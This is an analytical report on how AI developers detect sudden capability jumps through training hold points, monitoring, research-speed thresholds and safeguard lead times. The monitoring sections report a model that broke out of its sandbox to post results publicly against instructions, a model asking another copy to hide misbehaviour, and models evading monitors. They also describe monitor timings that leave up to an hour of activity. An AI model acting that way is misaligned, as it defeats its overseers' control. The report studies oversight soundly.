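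These figures probably overstate the cost of the chips alone, since the developer could use the chips for other research or to serve customers in the meantime. They leave out the commercial cost of a later release, which could be larger. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may also lose its lead. Even so, a developer can stop when it sees a strong enough reason. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

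A later hold point would be cheaper. Suppose the developer keeps training during the assessment but commits to stop at a sixfold rise in effective compute if it has no result by then. With an assessment starting on day 36, training stops on day 54 and resumes on day 66 if the result allows it. The 12 idle days cost about $75 million, or 13% of the run.

The small trial runs could help the developer avoid even that delay. A developer that expected a tenfold gain could have its testers ready and start the assessment on day 24. The result would arrive on day 54, and if it was reassuring, training could continue without a break. However, the testers would examine a weaker checkpoint, with only 2.7 times the effective compute of the last assessed model. By day 54, the model in training would have 2.25 times the effective compute of the tested checkpoint, compared with 1.5 times if the assessment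 had started on day 36. The developer would have to set a lower warning level to cover the difference, and add light tests just before day 54 to check that the model had improved about as much as expected.

Hold points also put $6 million a day at stake, so the people running the training will press for quick approval. METR's template addresses this by requiring both an internal committee and an outside organisation to approve the safety case. The developer could also set the conditions for continuing before day 0, including the scores that would keep the run on hold, so that changing them later would require an explanation.

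## Continuous monitoring of models in use

Developers use "monitoring" for two activities. Capability monitoring means repeatedly measuring what a model can do, for example by running the same benchmarks on every new version. Behaviour monitoring means watching what a model does while it works, usually with software that reads its actions and written reasoning and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

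An efficiency jump is a rise in capability, so monitoring capability is a more direct way to find one than monitoring behaviour. It can also start much earlier. During the main training run, a model only learns to predict text, so there is little behaviour to monitor until reinforcement learning begins and the model starts attempting tasks. In the reference case, reinforcement learning begins on day 90 at the earliest, 81 days after the new model overtook the old one.

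| What the developer looks at | Earliest day in the reference case | Kind of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, compared with the last training run | 5 | Capability |
| Light tests at each doubling of effective compute | 18 | Capability |
| The model's actions during reinforcement learning | 90 | Behaviour |
| The model's actions in internal use | 120 | Behaviour |
| Incidents and misuse after release | 180 | Behaviour |

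Even after day 90, behaviour monitoring could miss the jump. The software looks for misconduct such as data theft, not for a large gain in capability in a model that follows its instructions. With Astra, OpenAI recognised the gains in hacking from a few days of internal evaluations and from expert assessments. Reinforcement learning records how many tasks a model completes, and a sharp rise over the last model would be a sign of a jump, but this measures capability rather than behaviour, and someone has to compare the results.

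### OpenAI's long-running model

Behaviour monitoring can still reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when OpenAI paused access to an internal model. OpenAI had built the model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had allowed staff limited use of the model and monitored what it did.

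In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat tool, but it followed the benchmark's own instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it had to get out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and it took an hour to find a vulnerability. OpenAI reports that earlier models gave up on posting the results publicly.

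This helps explain why the existing tests had missed the problem. Nobody had much reason to test what an earlier model would do after an hour of failed attempts, because it would have stopped and returned to the user. Many of the company's safety controls also checked only one action at a time. Over hours of work, a model can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to something no one would have approved. The old tests may have been accurate for the old models, but a new architecture that made long tasks easier could make a developer's tests inadequate in the same way.

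The discovery was also partly luck. The model looked for a way out of the sandbox because two sets of instructions conflicted. Without that conflict, it might have finished the task inside the sandbox, and OpenAI would have learned nothing from this run about the model's ability to escape.

After pausing access, OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a session as a whole and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In the several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards. These results are encouraging, but the replay used the failures that had prompted the new safeguards, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would catch new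 kinds of failure.

### Coverage, speed and cost

In August, after the Hugging Face incident and the first results from Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring. It had previously focused on internal deployments and the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, and left out some other work involving tools. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, they cover all tool use.

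Part of this coverage would still work after a jump, because it includes any model beyond Sol, however large the gap and however little compute the model took. But OpenAI added the stricter rule for Astra only after tests suggested that the model might be at the Critical level. It had also left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it underestimated that model's abilities. Behaviour monitoring therefore can't make up for poor capability tests if developers use those tests to choose which models to monitor. A developer could avoid the problem by giving every new model the strictest monitoring until tests show that it needs less.

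The system first uses detectors that need little compute to check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence as a whole. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A model could therefore keep working for up to an hour, about as long as the July model took to find a way out of its sandbox.

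OpenAI has since shortened part of that time. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can now stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. The work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) adds that the company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic.

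These times describe how fast OpenAI can react to something a model does, not how soon it would learn that a model had become more capable. In the reference case, a 30-minute alert could come on day 90 at the earliest, and only if the model did something wrong.

OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and didn't disclose what share of its compute it monitors. If that share were 30%, the overhead would be 6% of its total compute.

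As a rough estimate for the reference case, suppose reinforcement learning costs $112 million, a fifth as much as the $560 million main run. If all of that were spent on inference, monitoring would add about $22 million, slightly more than the cost of a three-day stop for light tests. Monitoring the finished model would add further costs for as long as people used it.

### What Google and Anthropic watch

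Google's framework includes "post-market monitoring", which means watching for incidents and misuse after release. Google uses what it learns to inform its risk assessments and improve its tools and safeguards. Customers may find uses that the company's testers missed, so monitoring can correct an assessment that was too low. But in the reference case it starts on day 180, which is too late to give the first warning of a jump.

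Google also has a form of capability monitoring. It may run its early warning evaluations more often, or change the warning level, if progress is so fast that the safety buffer no longer seems adequate. This could help with a jump if someone notices it in time, but the wording lets Google decide whether to do either. Google can also raise the warning level after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the capability threshold and the risks remain acceptable.

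Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI-development work and have AI systems analyse them, a state it calls "eyes on everything". These systems would look for security threats, concerning behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company, and training that conflicts with the published constitution for its models. The plan is part of a roadmap that Anthropic describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments, though it promises to grade its progress openly.

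Such logs could contain the earliest evidence of a sudden gain in efficiency, including the decision to use a new architecture and the results of small trial runs. Anthropic's list doesn't include such gains, but Anthropic could add them. An AI system that reads the training records could compare each run with the previous one and alert the safety team within days if loss was falling much faster.

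### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check whether a company has understood its own models only if they see those models early enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test those by querying the finished product.

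In October, Anthropic started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, such as details of compute and training, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

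METR's work there has already produced a disagreement about capability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. The public learned this on November 5, 113 days later, though METR may have told Anthropic sooner. That gap is longer than the entire training run in the reference case. A review like this can correct a developer's judgement, but it is too slow to provide the initial warning.

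Secrecy is a particular problem for monitoring efficiency gains. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. Details of a much more efficient architecture would fit that description, so the public might learn that evaluators were worried without learning why.

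OpenAI's assessors have less access. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the November programme far narrower than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

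The four groups mostly study behaviour and the systems for monitoring it:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, with access to a sample of its checkpoints, according to the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
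- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment evaluations.

METR and Goodfire might notice a jump in capability because they can examine models during training, but finding one is not the main purpose of their work. Transluce would have trouble telling the public about a jump in an unreleased model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can study at least one such model but can't publish results about it. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would at least see the findings.

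### What ordinary use doesn't show

Some dangerous skills will rarely come up in ordinary work. If only one session in 100,000 gives a model a reason to use a particular skill, and staff run 10,000 sessions before release, the chance that the skill appears even once is about 10%. The company would need about 300,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95%, and the monitor would still have to recognise the skill when it appeared.

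Monitoring is more likely to reveal some dangerous skills than others. An agent that writes software runs into passwords, permissions and network limits every day, so unusual hacking ability may well show up. Staff at an AI company have little reason to ask for help with a biological weapon. Months of internal use without incident would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a model could give that help, whereas testers can ask for it directly.

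A model may also behave differently when it is aware of being watched. In a March review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's monitoring had found relevant incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) therefore concluded that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

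Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a related weakness, because that reasoning doesn't always reflect what the model is pursuing. OpenAI's Pachocki told reporters in August that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce it, according to Fortune (2026). In exercises this year, METR, an outside group, also found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

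### What monitoring can replace

Frequent capability measurements could replace training compute as the usual way to decide when a full assessment is due, with a fixed date as a backstop. The full assessment would still be needed, because a rise in benchmark scores doesn't establish whether a model could guide a novice through making a weapon.

Behaviour monitoring can only supplement capability tests, but developers could use it more as a trigger. A developer could promise a full assessment whenever a model does something dangerous that earlier models had failed to do, even if the action causes no harm. The July model's escape from its sandbox would have qualified. If the new model in the reference case did something similar a week into reinforcement learning, the assessment would start on day 97. Under Google's release rule, it might not start until day 150.

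Monitoring also limits the damage if a model turns out to be more capable than expected, since staff can stop an agent partway through an attack. It doesn't limit the damage if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't watch it or switch it off. The developer therefore needs to know what the model can do early enough to secure the weights, which is a reason to test capability during training even if all later use will be monitored.

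## Thresholds on the speed of AI progress

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research. If models do most of the research behind their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and other dangerous capabilities would arrive early too. All three companies therefore look partly at how fast AI is improving. If compute stayed flat, a tenfold jump in efficiency probably wouldn't cross such a threshold, even though it is very fast progress, because the thresholds also depend on how long the fast progress lasts and whether AI caused it.

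### Anthropic's doubling test

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires both a certain speed and a particular cause.

The speed condition is that Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The cause condition is that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or compute, could plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

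Doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. Anthropic's ordinary pace is ninefold a year (threefold from compute and threefold from efficiency), so the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, a year.

An earlier version left some readers unsure whether the doubling referred to progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in overall capabilities. This is much harder to double than productivity, because research also needs compute and each further improvement tends to take more effort.

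### A tenfold jump against the 81-fold bar

Suppose a tenfold jump comes on top of a year's ordinary threefold efficiency gain. If compute also triples, the total is 3 × 3 × 10, or 90-fold, which just meets the 81-fold speed condition. If compute stays flat, the same discovery brings the total to only 3 × 10, or 30-fold, and the condition isn't met. At flat compute, the jump would have to be 27-fold to meet it.

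The answer also depends on the period over which the developer measures. If a jump of size J happens within t years, the average pace relative to ordinary progress is

pace = s + ln J / (t × ln 9)

where s is 1 if compute keeps tripling every year and 0.5 if it stays flat. For a tenfold jump, this gives:

| Period measured | Pace if compute triples yearly | Pace if compute is flat |
|---|---|---|
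| 3 months | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| 6 months | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If compute stays flat, the jump looks like a doubling of the pace of progress for a little over eight months, and after two years the average is back to the ordinary pace. Anthropic explains the doubling in terms of a year but doesn't fix a period for measuring it. It can also act on a doubling it only expects, so it wouldn't have to wait a year. But a developer that believes it has found a single good architecture has little reason to expect another such jump next year.

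Comparing progress with the fastest past rate could also make the test almost useless for detecting the next jump if people found the new architecture, because their discovery would become part of the record of what humans can do without AI. Three generations over 18 months, with ordinary ninefold annual growth and one tenfold jump, would multiply effective compute by 270, or about 42-fold a year. A later doubling of the pace would then have to reach roughly 1,700-fold a year instead of 81-fold.

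### Who found the architecture

If human researchers found the architecture without much help from AI, the cause condition is not met, however large the jump. Anthropic intends this because it wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI development speeds up AI development, as it explains in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners. A threshold based only on overall pace would also count progress that came from new staff or more chips.

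However, a model whose abilities come from a human discovery could still start such a loop. The pace of progress up to a given model reflects the work of the people and older models that built it, and the new model's own contribution to research will appear only in its successors. After a jump, a developer therefore needs to test the new model's research ability directly, even if it is certain that people discovered the architecture.

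AI systems can already do some of this work. External testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the four insights. The problem suited AI unusually well because it had a clear measure of success and fast feedback. Small trials of new architectures share some of those features, but testing an idea at full size is slow and expensive.

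Credit for a discovery is likely to be shared between people and AI. During the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had competently carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it checked the positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody reported.

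Even if AI agents clearly did find the architecture, the speed condition would fail, because the total at flat compute is still only 30-fold. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 partly to settle cases like this. Under the revision, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The company argues that the trend might then continue, with AI's contribution offsetting a slowdown elsewhere.

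This is a reasonable way to define a runaway loop, but it weakens another use of the measure. In April, Anthropic had argued that if overall progress isn't accelerating, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't causing an acceleration. But suppose compute and efficiency each grow threefold a year, for a total of ninefold. If compute then stops growing and AI raises the yearly efficiency gain to ninefold, the total stays the same and the graph shows a steady trend, even though efficiency is improving twice as fast on a log scale.

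A developer could fix this by applying the doubling test to efficiency separately. Efficiency ordinarily improves threefold a year, so doubling that pace would mean a ninefold gain in a year, which the reference case's 30-fold gain would easily exceed. The developer would still need a reliable way to measure efficiency, and it would have to decide whether to act before it knew the cause of the gain.

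Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that companies will keep to their threshold definitions under pressure. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way around it. Anthropic admits that its threshold on the speed of AI progress has been difficult to define, and revised it twice within about three months.

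### OpenAI's and Google's thresholds

OpenAI sets its Critical level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign would be an agent that is better than human research scientists. The other would be a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks). That pace has to be sustainable for several months. If a model reaches this level, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

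OpenAI doesn't count compute in this definition, and its own example of a generation came mostly from post-training on the same base model, so progress could qualify without more compute. The main obstacle is the requirement to sustain the pace. In the reference case, progress over the 90 days averages 4.7 times the ordinary rate, which is close to five, but all of it comes from one model. At one generation every four weeks, three months would produce about three successive generations.

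One of Google's capability levels applies to models that have accelerated AI development to the point that progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't specify a multiple of the historical rate or a minimum duration. A higher level applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google recommends stronger protection against theft at each level. It can use its own research progress as evidence, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort than it does into using its models to accelerate AI development.

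| Developer | Required pace | Required duration | Jump found by people | Jump found by AI, flat compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline | Not fixed, but explained in terms of a year | Not met | Not met over a year (30-fold) |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace | Several months | Not met | Not met without further jumps |
| Google | "Substantially" faster | None stated | Not met | Possibly met |

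An AI-discovered jump is most likely to cross a threshold under Google's wording, because a single large gain could count. Google's wording also gives outsiders the least to check. Even if a jump crosses no speed threshold, any of the three developers could still find that the new model meets the separate condition about replacing researchers.

### How developers measure the pace

Nobody can measure AI progress with one benchmark for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of old and new benchmarks, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each model is and how difficult each benchmark is on the same scale. In a standard version, the expected score is

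score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests, so the index can compare new models with old ones that nobody tests any more.

Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. To look for acceleration, the company plots its models over time, leaving out those that don't advance its own frontier, so only a few points remain. It fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen model, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A result of 2 would mean that the index was rising twice as fast after that model as before it.

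The index is least precise for the newest models. Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could measure its score precisely. Another reasonable choice of benchmarks could also make the model look stronger or weaker.

Another measure is the length of task that a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. According to figures relayed in BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, this grew from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours by March 2026. The increase was more than 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but these figures don't show an acceleration either. The measure gets harder to use as models improve, because testers need longer tasks and people to complete them for comparison.

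Even with a good index, it takes time to distinguish a one-off jump from lasting acceleration. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year, a developer finishes a model every three months, and one model gains an extra 15 points, about as much as o1 gained over GPT-4o. Each later model would add 3.75 points at the ordinary pace, or 7.5 if progress had doubled. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 4.2. The scores predicted by the two explanations would differ by more than twice that error only after three more models, or nine months, while the whole training run in the reference case takes three months.

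### What developers reported in 2026

Mythos Preview was the first serious trial of Anthropic's method. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the company placed the break between the two lines. These results range from just under a doubling to far more than one. The forum essay *Over eight months of progress in two* argued that Anthropic had apparently made half a year's normal progress in two months, and asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

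Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what the advance was, so it may not have involved architecture, and compute may have grown as well. Technical staff estimated that the new model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, and that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

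The interviews are the most direct evidence for this conclusion, but also the evidence Anthropic is least able to publish. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail. However, its policy guarantees outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only once Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the research threshold, unless its oversight trust asks for a review sooner. If Anthropic wrongly credited a jump in progress to its staff, it would not trigger that guarantee.

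Results from later models don't fully settle whether the pace changed. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was on the expected trendline. The August Risk Report, as Mowshowitz summarises it, shows the less powerful Opus line on the old trend and the Mythos line several months ahead of it. That looks more like a one-time jump than a lasting doubling of the pace. In September, Mythos 5.1 was on what *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the "Mythos-era trend". If that trend is steeper than the old one, a model can be on it and still be part of an acceleration.

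Other evidence suggests that AI is contributing more to research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of acceleration in automated research. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's August report still placed progress below the doubling threshold, but with less confidence than before.

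That report also describes the doubling as a potential early warning. Anthropic worries most about effective compute rising between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Even with growing compute, the tenfold jump raises effective compute only 90-fold, less than a tenth of the bottom of that range. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report and objected that its argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR recommended larger staff surveys and more leading indicators.

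Such indicators matter because a developer that watches only the capability index can miss gains in a model's ability to speed up the developer's research. An internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, Model 2 solved 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would represent a model that could fully replace its research staff.

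## When a threshold is crossed before safeguards are ready

A developer may lack the safeguards its model needs even if a trigger goes off on time, because some safeguards take far longer to build than a model takes to train. In the reference case, a full assessment that starts when effective compute has risen fourfold produces results on day 66. If the results are bad, the developer's options depend largely on which safeguards it has already built.

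### Fast and slow safeguards

The fastest safeguards are restrictions, such as cutting off users, blocking answers on a subject, or stopping an internal job. After an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company immediately stopped using its most advanced models for research-cluster jobs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools.

Restarting that work safely took much longer. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, but then had to review each kind of job separately. It removed vulnerable shared services and rebuilt its networks so that one compromised service could not open a path to the internet. Many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to the new systems on August 18, and some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold on September 1.

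Security against governments is the slowest to build. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard to stop criminals and most other thieves, and expected it to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. Stopping a government from stealing a model's weights would take roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, considers Security Level 5 impossible at present.

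The table shows when each safeguard would be ready in the reference case if the developer started work on day 66.

| Safeguard | Documented lead time | Ready in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting access or stopping internal jobs | Immediate | Day 66 |
| Stronger protections against misuse (Astra) | Four weeks, building on earlier work | Day 94 |
| Isolating research systems (OpenAI) | More than a month, and then still unfinished | Day 98 or later |
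| ASL-3 filters and security (Anthropic) | Up to 20 months | As late as day 670 |
| Security against states | Unknown | Unknown |

Better protections against misuse could be ready before internal use starts on day 120, and the isolated research systems might be too. If a developer had done nothing towards ASL-3, its safeguards might not be ready until well over a year after the release on day 180.

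An earlier warning would be of limited help. If the developer noticed the jump on day 5 by comparing loss with the last run, it would gain 61 days. That could be enough to isolate its research systems, but it is a small part of 20 months. The developer therefore has to start on the slow safeguards before it sees any sign of a jump, or be willing to stop when one occurs.

### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary rule

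Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to treat a model as having passed a capability threshold unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule works well for an unexpected jump in capability, since the developer doesn't need to prove that a model is dangerous before applying safeguards.

If the required safeguards weren't ready, the policy let Anthropic use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance but were faster or simpler. For example, it could send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or secure the weights by keeping them on an isolated network used for nothing else. If interim measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. The pause on training equally capable models would end once the security standard was in place, even if the protections against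 misuse weren't ready.

Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, because interim measures were available. But one such measure, an isolated network that meets the standard, is quick only for a company that has already built one.

Anthropic applied the precautionary rule on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. It tightened security around the model's weights and added classifiers, separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next tier, ASL-4.

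Anthropic could take this precaution because it had been preparing this tier since 2023. Eight days before the release, it had also made the security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) than through theft. That may be right, but a developer short of time has an incentive to loosen the standard when it can't finish the safeguard.

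### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 in detail, so it had no comparable tier ready for the next threshold. Under the old policy, reaching that threshold without safeguards would have required a pause. Version 3 of the policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

The promise had exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version went further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

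Anthropic made the change mainly because it would fall behind if it paused alone. Williams and Freund report another reason, that the old rule discouraged honesty. If declaring a threshold crossed could stop the company's work, its staff had a strong incentive to find that the model was still below it. Anthropic also came to see detailed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid.

In place of the general promise, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

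- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary.
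- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here refers only to the threshold for automating AI research. A jump that let a model help design new biological weapons but left it short of that threshold would not trigger either promise of delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to doing so.

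A new architecture could give Anthropic the lead described in the first commitment. But Anthropic would need clear evidence about rivals that keep their own architectures secret, and its obligation to delay ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first reacted badly to version 3. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their own promises. They also thought that a report admitting to high risk while defending a release would cause less alarm than a pause. They later became more positive, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and thought it better to be honest than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the Risk Reports and the published safety goals, but wanted more unconditional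 commitments, such as minimum spending on those goals.

Losing the promise matters more for a sudden jump than for steady progress. When capabilities rise gradually, a company that works hard on its safety goals may finish the safeguards in time. After a jump it probably can't, and pausing is the main way to get more time. Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models in November 2026 although no rule required it to, so pauses are still possible without the promise, but they are harder for outsiders to predict.

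### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's rule was stricter on paper. Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, though it need not have them all in place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet specified these safeguards when it adopted the rule in 2025.

The Hugging Face incident and the first worrying test results from Astra came within weeks of each other. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to strengthen its research systems. On August 6, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's results as reasons for slowing down, so the results were not the sole cause of the pause.

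OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, while it trained and tested models at a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Neither company stopped development altogether.

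Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule is debatable. OpenAI usually treats a threshold as crossed if it can't rule that out, so the rule would have taken effect on August 6. OpenAI announced stricter controls the next day, but by its own account it was still defining security requirements over the following weeks, while some training continued. On a strict reading of the rule, all development of Astra should have stopped until those requirements were complete. OpenAI could reply that the requirements it specified on August 7 were sufficient and that it allowed only work that met them.

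The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1 and released it as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

The evidence was still somewhat mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that required Astra to break into a widely used, hardened browser without expert guidance. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If OpenAI had waited for consistent results across every test, it would have acted much later, if at all.

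OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received it first, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. In tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. Other layers, such as classifiers and monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

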